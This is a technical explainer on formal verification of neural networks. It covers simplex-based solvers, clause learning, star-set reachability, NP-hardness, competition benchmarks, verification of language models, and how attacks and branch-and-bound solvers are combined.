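Reluplex builds on the simplex method, an algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a value for every variable and repairs violated constraints one at a time, even if a repair breaks another constraint. Katz and colleagues extended it to ReLUs by treating each neuron's input and output as separate variables whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU. The solver fixes violated linear constraints first, then repairs a ReLU, and splits on a neuron only after repairing it repeatedly.

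The repairs on the example could go as follows. The solver looks for an output of at most zero and starts with x, a and b at 0, where the output is 0.2. It raises a to 0.018, which brings the output to zero. But a should still be 0, because the input to its ReLU, x − 0.7, is negative. The solver therefore moves x to 0.718, so that x − 0.7 equals 0.018. This raises the output to 0.718, so the solver raises a again, then moves x again.

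| Repairs of neuron a | x | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71818 | 0.718 |
| 2 | 0.78347 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 0.78941 | 0.0059 |
| 4 | 0.78995 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 0.789995 | 0.00005 |

The counterexamples begin at x = 0.79. Each repair closes ten elevenths of the remaining distance, so x gets closer to 0.79 but never reaches it. After five repairs to the same neuron, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron "on" and one with it "off". In the "on" case, a = x − 0.7 is an ordinary equation, and simplex finds a counterexample by moving x to exactly 0.79, where the output is zero and b is correctly 0.

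In the "off" case, the output equals 0.2 + x + 20b. Neither x nor b can be negative, so the output cannot reach zero and the solver rules out the case. In general, a case is unsatisfiable if one of its equations fails even when every variable takes its most favourable value, as Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023) state in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. When Marabou writes out a proof of an unsat answer, it records an equation of this kind for every case it ruled out.

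Some searches need no splits. For example, Katz and colleagues work through a network with two hidden neurons whose output always equals its input. Reluplex finds an input, 0.5, that gives an output of at least 0.5 using only repairs. In harder searches it splits often, but rarely on every neuron. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often tightened the bounds enough to determine whether each of the others was active or inactive. Finding the counterexample to the eighth property took 116,697 splits, nested at most 69 deep, in a network with 300 ReLUs.

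Katz and colleagues also compared Reluplex with four general-purpose logic solvers and Gurobi, a mixed-integer programming solver, on eight simple queries that all had a solution. Reluplex solved all eight within the four-hour limit per query, and none of the others solved more than three. Gurobi was quick when it could avoid splitting and otherwise ran out of time. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* later used tighter limits on each neuron and found nearest counterexamples 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, so Gurobi's results don't show that mixed-integer programming is the weaker design.

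Marabou, Reluplex's successor, now uses DeepSoI by default instead of the repair procedure. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Marabou 2.0*. DeepSoI adds up the errors of all the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero. For neuron a, we can measure the error as the smaller of a and a − (x − 0.7), since one of them is zero when the ReLU is correct. The total becomes linear once the solver chooses a provisional state for each neuron, and the solver changes these choices at random.

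If DeepSoI first guesses that both neurons in the example are off, the lowest total error among relaxed solutions with an output of at most zero is about 0.026. When it changes the guess for a to "on", the total error reaches zero for any x from 0.79 to 0.8, so it finds a counterexample without splitting. According to Wu and colleagues, DeepSoI provably converges to a solution if one exists, and consistently outperforms the old procedure. If DeepSoI doesn't succeed within a case, Marabou splits on the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the total error.

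Marabou has also found violations in systems that are hard to write as a standard network file. One is Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. Researchers checked the property that users can't get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. The property held for the vast majority of the job profiles they examined, but Marabou found some for which it failed.

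### Learning from failed cases

Plain branch and bound does not record why a case failed. Suppose the neurons a and b belong to a larger network with many other unstable neurons. The combination "a off, b on" is impossible whatever the other neurons do, but the solver may reach the same contradiction under thousands of combinations of the others.

*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) introduced NeuralSAT, which avoids this with clause learning, a technique from solvers for logical formulas. When NeuralSAT reaches a contradiction, it identifies the decisions that caused it and stores a rule that excludes that combination. In the example, the rule would be "a is on or b is off". If the solver later turns b on, it uses the rule to turn a on immediately.

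The paper illustrates this on a small network with two inputs, x₁ from −1 to 1 and x₂ from −2 to 2:

x₃ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1)
x₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
x₅ = −x₃ + x₄ − 1

The property is that the output x₅ is never positive. The search takes four rounds.

1. A relaxation shows only that x₅ ≤ 1, so NeuralSAT guesses that x₄ is off.
2. The bound falls to x₅ ≤ −1, which leaves no room for a counterexample. NeuralSAT learns that x₄ must be on and withdraws the guess.
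3. With x₄ on, the bound is x₅ ≤ 0.5. The same calculation shows that x₃ is at least 0.5, so x₃ must be on too, without a guess.
4. With both neurons on, an LP finds no input with a positive output. No guess is left to withdraw, so the answer is unsat.

Had the LP in the last round found a solution, its input would have been a counterexample.

The learned rules also let NeuralSAT skip back over several decisions at once. Suppose it has made six decisions and the contradiction involves only the third and the sixth. It returns to the third, keeps it and reverses the sixth, without trying the alternatives to the fourth and fifth. Reluplex could also undo several splits at once, though it didn't keep rules in this way.

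If the search takes too long, for instance more than 300 cases, NeuralSAT restarts with a different order of decisions. It keeps the rules it has learned, because they are true of the network in any order. Duong and colleagues found that clause learning and restarts together increased the number of problems solved on a difficult benchmark by 53%.

A solver can reuse information from one network when it searches another. After developers retrain a network to remove a fault, most of the old search may still apply. DeepInc, which Yang, Chi and colleagues built on Marabou, checks whether the reasons for closing each old case are still valid. It also looks for a new counterexample in the case that contained the old one and in nearby cases.

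### Star sets and the complete set of counterexamples

The solvers described so far stop at the first counterexample. Reachability analysis instead passes the whole region of inputs through the network, layer by layer, to compute every output the network can produce on it. It then checks whether any of those outputs violates the property.

Tools such as NNV and nnenum represent these sets as star sets. A star set consists of a centre c, some direction vectors v₁, ..., v_m and linear constraints on how far to go in each direction:

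{ c + λ₁v₁ + ... + λ_m v_m : Aλ ≤ d }

A layer's weights and biases change the centre and the directions but leave the constraints on λ unchanged. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that this takes less computation than updating a polytope stored as a list of inequalities, the representation that earlier tools used. An unstable ReLU splits the set in two. One part gets the constraint that the neuron's input is at least zero. The other gets the opposite constraint, and the neuron's value is set to zero in all of that part's vectors.

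The constraints on λ always correspond to constraints on the original inputs, so the solver can trace any part of the output back to the inputs that produce it. In the example, λ is x, and the initial star set is the interval from 0 to 1. Neuron a splits it at 0.7. Neuron b is off throughout the left part and splits the right part at 0.8, which leaves three sets.

| Inputs | Output formula | Outputs | Inputs with output ≤ 0 |
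|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.7 | 0.2 + x | 0.2 to 0.9 | none |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 7.9 − 10x | −0.1 to 0.9 | 0.79 to 0.8 |
| 0.8 to 1 | −8.1 + 10x | −0.1 to 1.9 | 0.8 to 0.81 |

Adding the condition "output ≤ 0" to each set gives all the counterexamples, which form the interval from 0.79 to 0.81. This is much more useful to a developer than a single counterexample, which doesn't show whether the flaw is isolated or affects half the region. The interval shows where the fault starts and ends, so a system could switch to a backup for inputs in that range.

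However, the analysis has to follow every set to the end, even after finding a violation in one of them. Even so, *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that exact star-set analysis was on average almost 19 times faster than Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks. NNV can also run an approximate version, which keeps a single, larger star set instead of splitting. This version can prove a property, but a violation in its output set may be spurious.

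Tracing back also works with representations other than star sets. In *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) store each set by its corners, edges and faces. They computed exact output sets for a CIFAR-10 network under changes to individual pixels, and their method can recover the inputs that lead to any part of the output set.

### What completeness promises

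A complete solver eventually answers either sat or unsat for any problem it accepts. Solvers that split on neurons can guarantee this because a network has finitely many ReLUs and therefore finitely many cases. Once every neuron in a case is fixed, an LP settles it. This guarantee depends on three assumptions.

One condition is that the network is piecewise linear. This includes networks with ReLU, max pooling and ordinary convolutional layers, but excludes those with smooth activations such as the sigmoid and tanh. Because these functions are curved, splitting a neuron's range makes the relaxation tighter but never exact, so splitting never produces a set of cases that an LP can settle. Marabou handles the sigmoid and tanh by adding lines to the relaxation where it has produced a spurious candidate, and its mixed-integer mode can only approximate them.

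Splitting only on inputs gives a weaker guarantee, even for ReLU networks. If the lowest margin is positive, the boxes eventually become small enough for the bounds to prove it. If it is negative, some box eventually lies inside the violating region, and any point tested there is a counterexample. If it is exactly zero, the search may never finish. With the constant 0.3, the example network has a single counterexample, x = 0.8. Repeated halving never produces a boundary at 0.8, so the interval around it is never resolved. A solver that splits on neurons cuts at 0.8 and finds the counterexample immediately.

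Another assumption is exact arithmetic. Reluplex uses floating-point numbers for speed and regularly corrects the accumulated rounding error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a sound result.

The last is unlimited time. In practice, a longer time limit lets a complete solver settle more problems, but it does not help a solver that relies on a single relaxation, which has no further cases to examine.

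## What stops an exact solver from finishing?

How much time a complete solver needs depends on the network, the region and even on how someone wrote the network down.

### A logic puzzle as a network

Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. The SAT ReLU benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, illustrates why by turning Boolean formulas into networks. A Boolean formula has variables that are true or false, and its standard form is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not d". Deciding whether some choice of values makes every clause true is itself NP-complete, so a fast method for doing this would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

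A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, and two outputs. The network uses the following weights.

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false.
2. Each clause gets one hidden neuron, ReLU(1 − t), where t adds up the clause's terms and "not a" counts as 1 − a. The neuron is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.
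3. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these c neurons. It reaches 1 only if every clause holds.
4. Each variable gets two more neurons, combined as ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). This is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, and positive in between. The second output, y₂, adds these up over all variables.

A counterexample is an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, and one exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

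The four clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b" have no solution, because each of the four possible assignments breaks one clause. Yet at (0.5, 0.5) the terms of every clause add up to 1 and y₁ = 1. Only the second output, which is also 1 there, rules this input out.

The triangle relaxation loses this safeguard. On the interval from 0 to 1, it allows ReLU(2x − 1) to be as large as x, so y₂ can be 0 everywhere. This makes (0.5, 0.5) a spurious candidate, and the solver has to split. If the solver fixes the neuron ReLU(2a − 1) as off, the condition on y₂ forces a = 0. If it fixes the neuron as on, the condition forces a = 1. Each split therefore amounts to guessing the truth value of one variable, and with the benchmark's maximum of 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ combinations.

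### What the hardness result implies

Unless P = NP, no method decides every such problem in time polynomial in the network's size. This holds even for shallow networks, since the construction needs only one hidden layer. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) also notes that verifying a two-layer network is NP-hard. The same limit applies to attacks, because an attack that always found an existing counterexample in polynomial time could also solve Boolean satisfiability in polynomial time.

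The NP-completeness result concerns the worst case, and people don't generally train networks to encode logic puzzles. Boolean satisfiability is also NP-complete, but solvers routinely handle industrial instances with millions of variables.

The construction also needs a new input for every variable. With few inputs, most combinations of on and off neurons never occur. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a flat boundary, and N such boundaries divide a space of d dimensions into at most

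C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + ... + C(N, d)

pieces. For 300 neurons and five inputs, that is about 20 billion, against 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations on paper. The ACAS Xu networks spread their 300 neurons over six layers, which allows more pieces, but solvers now cope with them well. Their verification times originally ranged from seconds to days. In the 2026 competition, three tools decided all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of 116 seconds each.

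### Unstable neurons and the size of the region

*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) argues that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need branching, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need branching. The number of unstable neurons depends on the region as well as the network. In the example network, f(x) = 0.2 + x − 11·ReLU(x − 0.7) + 20·ReLU(x − 0.8), a region of radius 0.1 around 0.5 has no unstable neurons, so solving one linear program is enough. At radius 0.25 the first neuron is unstable, and at radius 0.5 both are.

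That paper trains networks so that more of their ReLUs stay stable. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) criticizes methods of this kind because they don't verify the original network. Its own method looks for neurons that become stable during the search, in the case the solver is examining.

### Loose bounds in deep networks

Each layer's relaxation starts from values that the previous layer's relaxation has already loosened, so the error can accumulate. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always outputs x. If we chain several copies and let x range from −1 to 1, the final output still equals x, but the triangle relaxation allows it to exceed x by an amount that grows with depth.

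| Copies in a row | Largest true gap | Largest gap in the relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.31 |

To prove that the gap stays below 0.6, a solver doesn't need to split for one copy but does for two. In this example, one split at x = 0 is enough at any depth because it fixes every neuron in every copy. In a trained network, neurons in the same layer depend on different combinations of inputs, so one split usually fixes only a few of them and the solver must keep splitting.

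### Activations other than ReLU

König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers with default settings on 79 image classifiers at ε = 0.012. The table shows the share of MNIST instances that at least one tool decided.

| Network type (MNIST) | Five CPU tools | Three GPU tools |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 77% | 92% |
| ReLU with max pooling | 1% | 32% |
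| Tanh | 93% | 53% |
| Sigmoid | 97% | 51% |

Much of the difficulty of an activation depends on how well a given tool supports it. The CPU figure for tanh comes from VeriNet, the only one of the five CPU tools that accepts tanh. VeriNet decided 556 of 600 instances, but it decided none on the CIFAR-10 tanh networks, where the GPU tools decided 83%. The GPU tools did far better on plain ReLU networks than on the others, which fits the usual view that curved activations are harder. However, the networks in each row also differ in size and training, so the rows don't isolate the effect of the activation.

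### Why parameter count is a poor guide

Ladner and colleagues' results from the 2026 competition show that α,β-CROWN decided every instance on the largest network but struggled with some of the smallest networks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 (61.5%) |
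| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| cGAN | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The cGAN networks generate a road image and then estimate the distance to the vehicle in it. They are large, but only five input values vary. Some VGG16 properties allow changes to only one pixel, which leaves most of the network's neurons stable, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values.

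Transformers are difficult because of attention, which lets one part of the input affect how the network processes another. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, then passes the results through softmax, which uses exponentials and division. A solver has to relax each of these operations, and as with sigmoid and tanh, splitting never makes the relaxation exact.

The transformer and VGG16 results aren't directly comparable. The benchmark's designers kept only hard transformer instances, removing those that a basic bound could prove or that PGD with 1,000 restarts could refute. Each remaining instance had a limit of 100 seconds, compared with an average of 20 minutes for the VGG16 instances. The results show that solvers can finish on some instances involving a network with 138 million parameters, but not that VGG16 is easier to verify than a small transformer for the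 same kind of region.

### How often does the time run out?

For the competition's Challenging Certified Training benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with a method meant to make proofs easier. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 (4.99%) remained undecided, and those alone took almost 35 days of computing.

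| Dataset and ε | Network | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In the first two rows, too many cases are undecided to tell which network is more robust. The standard network is robust on between 66.04% and 72.62% of the images, and the wide one on between 60.28% and 74.61%.

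The larger regions, with ε = 8/255, produced fewer timeouts than the smaller ones. Kaulen trained separate networks for each ε, so this doesn't contradict the effect of region size on a fixed network. Training for a larger ε probably makes more neurons stable, but it also reduces accuracy. The networks for 8/255 classify about 57% of unchanged images correctly, compared with about 84% for 2/255.

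The benchmark has 60 of these tasks, chosen to cover a range of difficulty, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN decided 38 of the 60 in the competition, with an average time limit of six minutes. Proofs seem to take most of the effort, since the minimal tool SuperSimple found as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (11) but did not complete any proofs.

### Making the same function harder to verify

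ReLUSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that a property becomes harder to verify. It replaces stable neurons with unstable ones while keeping the network semantically equivalent, so the output for every input stays the same. A simple way to achieve this uses an identity that holds for any numbers x and τ:

x = τ + ReLU(x − τ) − ReLU(τ − x)

In the example network, we can replace the term x with 0.3 + ReLU(x − 0.3) − ReLU(0.3 − x). The function and its counterexamples stay the same, apart from possible rounding differences. But the region from 0 to 1 now has four unstable neurons instead of two, which raises the number of on-off combinations from 4 to 16. The triangle relaxation's lower bound also drops from −1.64 to −1.70.

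The difference barely affects a gradient-based attack. Below 0.3, the first new neuron is off and the second contributes a slope of 1. Above 0.3, the second is off and the first contributes the same slope. Backpropagation therefore returns the same gradient as before, except exactly at 0.3, where common software sets the slope of both ReLUs to zero. From the same start, PGD follows the same path to the same result, with slightly more computation per step.

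The 2026 benchmark applies ReLUSplitter to networks from earlier competitions, including ACAS Xu, and gives solvers three times as long on the rewritten versions. A long solving time can therefore result from how a network is written, and is weak evidence by itself about whether the network's function has hidden counterexamples.

### How far have proofs got with language models?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that in the worst case, a sound verifier that can only run the model would have to try them all.

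Verifiers that use the model's weights usually work with embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. They check a continuous region around the embeddings of one text instead of a list of possible texts. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) encloses such a region in a zonotope, a shape defined by a centre and a set of directions with bounded coefficients. It passes the zonotope through the layers and checks whether the result overlaps a set of unsafe outputs. As with NNV's approximate star sets, an overlap may be spurious.

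The competition's safeNLP benchmark avoids most of the difficulty by verifying only a small classifier with about 4,000 parameters. A language model turns sentences into embeddings beforehand, and each region is a box around the embeddings of several rewordings of one sentence. A proof covers the classifier only on that box, and the embedding of another rewording could fall outside it.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report end-to-end verification of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, but only for very small regions. The embedding changes they allow are 3% to 7% as large as the change from the nearest token swap, so each region contains no text other than the original. The end-to-end bounds also fall short of a proof because they rely on an error term estimated from samples and then doubled for safety, although 450 tests found no counterexample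 to the certificates. On a version with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while attacks showed that the property could hold in at most 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

Memory is another limit. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note that standard implementations of bound propagation must fit all the weights and relaxation coefficients on one GPU. They adapt two techniques from large-model training to spread this data over several GPUs.

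Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify one part of a model at a time. Researchers often study a layer through a simpler stand-in network whose neurons are easier to interpret, and Ladner and Althoff bound how much the two can differ. An attack finds a difference that actually occurs, which gives a lower bound on the largest difference, and a verifier proves an upper bound. The method works for layers of GPT-2 and for stand-ins from Llama 3.2 1B.

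Their verifiers do not yet scale to a full model because the bounds become too loose as they pass through the layers. They therefore build the region they verify for each layer from sampled inputs, so the proof doesn't cover everything that earlier layers could produce. A proof for the whole model would require all possible outputs of each block to fit inside the region verified for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified region was still about five times too small.

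Work on better enclosures continues. The NeuralSAT team's publications for the 2026 competition include *ZonoGPT: Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, September 2026). An abstract domain is a way of enclosing sets of values, such as a box or a zonotope. On its own, it can support a sound proof but not a complete solver.

For a full language model and realistic changes to its input text, searching for counterexamples is still the practical option. Ladner and Althoff replaced single words with synonyms and found that GPT-2 changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases. Finding such a change only requires running the model, so the same test works on models far too large for any current verifier.

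## How do current tools combine the two kinds of search?

The lowest margin among the inputs an attack has tried is an upper bound on the lowest margin in the region, and a solver's relaxation gives a lower bound. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) describes branch and bound in terms of these two bounds. The property is false if the upper bound is zero or negative, and true if the lower bound is positive.

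On the example network, f(x) = 0.2 + x − 11·ReLU(x − 0.7) + 20·ReLU(x − 0.8), an attack that ends at x = 0 gives an upper bound of 0.2 on the lowest output, and the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −1.64. Neither method has settled the property yet, because the lowest output could be anywhere between these bounds.

### The usual order

Li and colleagues describe the order in which α,β-CROWN typically works.

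1. Run PGD from a large batch of starting inputs. If it finds a counterexample, stop and return sat.
2. Compute one lower bound for the whole region, without splitting. If it is positive, stop and return unsat.
3. Run branch and bound until every case is closed, a counterexample turns up or the time runs out.

The third stage reuses the second stage's limits on each neuron's input. It also searches for counterexamples again, this time inside each case.

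Other tools in the 2026 competition vary this order, according to the descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce. SuperSimple stops after the second stage, where it tries fixed slopes, then tuned slopes if those fail. NNV starts with simulated inputs instead of PGD, then encloses the output with increasingly precise but slower methods, ending with exact analysis where possible. Agate runs its attack and its proof method in parallel, although both use the GPU on all but very small models.

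### Why attack first?

Suppose an attack takes one second and the solver needs 100 seconds to settle the same property. Running the attack first saves time overall if it refutes more than one property in 100. When a property is true, the attack finds no counterexample and adds one second, or 1%, to the solver's time.

α,β-CROWN's attack is short compared with a hard proof. By default, it computes at most 6,400 gradients, roughly as much computation as bounding several thousand cases once. A GPU can bound more cases than that in a single batch, and a hard proof may need many batches.

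The time saved on false properties can also be much more than 99 seconds, since the solver may not finish at all. De Palma and colleagues wrote in 2022 that fast proofs depend on tight relaxations, whereas refuting a property typically means finding a counterexample with an attack. So if an attack succeeded on a training image, they stopped adjusting the network to tighten its relaxation on that image.

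Running a bounding pass before the attack can be better when a user expects nearly all properties to be true and easy to prove, because a single pass settles most of them and the attack only needs to run on the rest. Li and colleagues note that users can change the order of the components.

### How one search helps the other

The simplest exchange is the candidate check described earlier, which takes only one forward pass through the real network.

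A spurious candidate can still be a good place to start an attack. In the earlier example of a network that averages f over 100 inputs, only about 3 in 10¹⁴ random starts led PGD to a counterexample.

The line bound for each input is 0.2 − 2.3x, which is lowest at x = 1, so the relaxation's candidate sets every input to 1. The output there is 1.9, the highest in the region, so the candidate is spurious. But the slope at 1 is 10, so PGD with short steps moves every input down to 0.8, where the output is −0.1. An attack that starts from this candidate succeeds with any number of inputs. The example is favourable because the inputs don't interact. In an ordinary network, the candidate may lead to the wrong minimum, as a random start can.

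Splitting also helps an attack, because each case is smaller than the original region. If the solver splits the input ranges of the 20-input network at 0.7, one input at a time, then each split input ranges only from 0.7 to 1 in the cases that contain the counterexample with every input at 0.8.

| Inputs confined to 0.7–1 | Random starts that succeed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.026% |
| 5 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 35% |
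| 14 or more | 100% |

This is why α,β-CROWN runs its attack again inside the cases that splitting produces. However, ten splits produce up to 1,024 cases, and only one confines all ten inputs to the upper range. A solver that reaches this case early avoids a lot of computation.

A failed attack could help choose the next case. If its lowest margin is 0.01 in one case and 2 in another, the first looks more promising. The ordering methods described below instead rank cases by the relaxation's bound, which the solver has to compute anyway.

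### The likeliest wrong label first

With ten classes, a robustness property consists of nine properties, one for each wrong class. A counterexample to any of the nine refutes the robustness property, so it makes sense to start with the class most likely to have one.

*Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) ranks the classes by a rough upper bound on each class's score over the region. Suppose the correct class always scores at least 2.0, and three wrong classes can reach at most 1.5, 2.6 and 3.1. The class limited to 1.5 can never outscore the correct class, so the method drops it. The solver then checks the class that can reach 3.1, then the one that can reach 2.6. Ranking the classes by their scores on the original image would be simpler, but it would ignore the size of the region.

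Wan and colleagues added this ordering to three existing verifiers, MipVerify, DeepZ and Neurify, and reported speed-ups of up to 36 times for reasonable values of ε. The method doesn't change how a verifier handles each class, so a complete verifier remains complete.

Some of the same researchers developed the idea further in 2021 under the name "eager falsification". *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes that version as ranking wrong labels by "affinity", a measure of how similar two labels are.

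Ordering the classes helps only when the property is false, because proving a true property requires covering every remaining class. Proofs can still benefit from dropping classes that cannot yield a counterexample and handling the rest one at a time. A property about a single output, such as f(x) > 0, has no classes to order.

### The most suspicious case first

The same idea applies to the cases in branch and bound. A basic solver takes them in the order in which they arose, so it finishes all cases at one depth before starting the next. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, instead give each open case a score for how likely it is to contain a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues, an overlapping team, use the same score:

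score = λ · (depth / K) + (1 − λ) · (bound / lowest bound)

Depth is the number of splits that led to the case, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, and λ is a weight, normally 0.5. The first term is there because each split makes the relaxation more accurate, so a violation is more likely to be real if the bound is still negative after many splits. The second term is larger when the relaxation allows a more serious violation.

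The 20-input network shows why both terms matter. Its bound for the whole region is −2.1. After one split at 0.7, the bound is −2.05 for the upper case (input above 0.7) and −1.985 for the lower case, so the solver correctly chooses the upper one. Each further split in the right direction raises the bound by 0.05, so after three splits in total it is −1.95. This is less negative than the lower case's −1.985, so a solver using the bound alone would switch to the lower case. With 40 ReLUs and λ = 0.5, the current branch scores 0.502 and the lower case 0.485, so the solver continues on the current branch.

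With one split per confined input, the solver reaches the case with ten confined inputs after computing 21 bounds, one for the region and two for each split. It would need to compute more than 1,000 if it took the cases in order of depth.

#### Adaptive tree exploration

The score is only an estimate, and a solver that always follows it may spend all its time in the wrong part of the tree. Fukuda and colleagues' tool, ABONN, therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Starting from the whole region, it repeatedly chooses between the two halves of a case by comparing

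R + c · √(2 · ln N / n)

where R is the highest score found in that half, n is the number of cases already examined there, N is the number examined in both halves together plus the parent, and c is 0.2 by default. Suppose one half has a score of 0.6 and 27 examined cases, and the other has 0.5 and 3 cases. Then N is 31, and the totals are 0.70 and 0.80. ABONN chooses the second half, because it has barely looked there.

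#### Order-leading exploration

Zhang and colleagues' tool, Oliva, comes in two versions. The greedy version always picks the half with the higher score. The other borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes many random choices early and fewer later. Its "temperature" T starts at 1 and falls by 1% each round. With probability exp(−gap/T), where the gap is the difference between the two scores, it picks one of the halves at random; otherwise it picks the higher-scoring half. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, it picks the lower-scoring half about 41% of the time at the start, but less than 1% of the time after 300 rounds.

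Both teams compared their tools with a basic solver that uses the same bounds and splitting rule, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The table shows how many robustness properties each solver settled.

| Comparison | Dataset | Problems | Basic solver | With ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABONN | MNIST | 216 | 154 | 149 |
| ABONN | CIFAR-10 | 336 | 76 | 248 |
| Oliva, greedy | MNIST | 178 | 161 | 162 |
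| Oliva, greedy | CIFAR-10 | 512 | 115 | 377 |

Ordering made almost no difference to the totals on MNIST but more than tripled them on CIFAR-10. Oliva's greedy version was typically about twice as fast as the basic solver, and 81 times as fast in the best case.

The two versions of Oliva performed similarly overall. The greedy version solved 40 problems that a single run of the random version missed, and the random version solved 11 that the greedy one missed. The random version has the advantage of exploring the tree differently when rerun with a different seed. On one problem, several runs eventually produced a counterexample, while ABONN found none even when run past the time limit.

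Zhang and colleagues prove that Oliva is complete, because it changes the order of the cases but never drops one. The same reasoning applies to ABONN. As expected, Oliva was faster than the basic solver on false properties and about as fast on true ones. ABONN showed the same pattern on one MNIST network. On a CIFAR-10 network, ABONN was also faster on true properties, which surprised Fukuda and colleagues. They suspect that the new order happened to improve the choice of neurons to split.

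### Searching over neuron states

Two methods from 2022 look for a counterexample by changing which neurons are on and off, instead of moving an input around the region.

The branch-and-bound attack by Huan Zhang and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, uses a solver's techniques only to search for counterexamples. At each depth it keeps only the most promising cases, a strategy known as beam search. It also takes inputs from failed attacks that came close to violating the property, fixes many neurons to the states they have on those inputs, and searches over the states of the remaining neurons. Zhang and colleagues reported that it found counterexamples on hard problems where attacks on the input alone had failed. Because it discards cases, it isn't complete and can't help prove a true property.

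Marabou remains complete when it uses DeepSoI, the sum-of-infeasibilities search described earlier, because the solver splits a case whenever the search fails there. The search directly helps with false properties, but it can also help with true ones, because a failed search guides Marabou's choice of the next split.

### Skipping steps in a proof

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a solver computes many useless bounds. If a case needs 13 splits before its bound becomes positive, a basic solver computes 14 bounds, counting the one for the whole region, and the first 13 show only that it has to keep splitting.

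The bound usually rises with each split. In a test with α,β-CROWN on five networks, it never fell along 97% to 99% of the paths through the tree for four of the networks, and along 72% for the fifth. Finding the point where the bound turns positive is therefore like finding a position in an almost sorted list, which doesn't require checking every entry. Ren and colleagues' tool, BMiner, searches for this point in two ways.

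- The exponential version tries depths 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. If the bound is negative at 8 and positive at 16, it narrows the gap by halving, through depths 12, 14 and 13. That makes nine bounds instead of 14.
- The gradient version extrapolates. If the bound is −2.0 for the whole region and −1.5 after four splits, it has risen by 0.125 per split and should reach zero at depth 16, so the tool tries that depth next.

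BMiner has to choose several neurons at once to jump ahead, and it picks those with the highest current scores. It still examines every case that branches off the path afterwards. If the bound dips along the way, BMiner may overshoot, which takes extra time but cannot make a false property look proved.

Compared with α,β-CROWN, the exponential version reduced the average solving time by about 4%, and the gradient version reduced it by 17% to 29%, depending on the network. Results on single problems ranged from a 44.7% reduction to a 16.7% increase, with the largest improvements on long paths.

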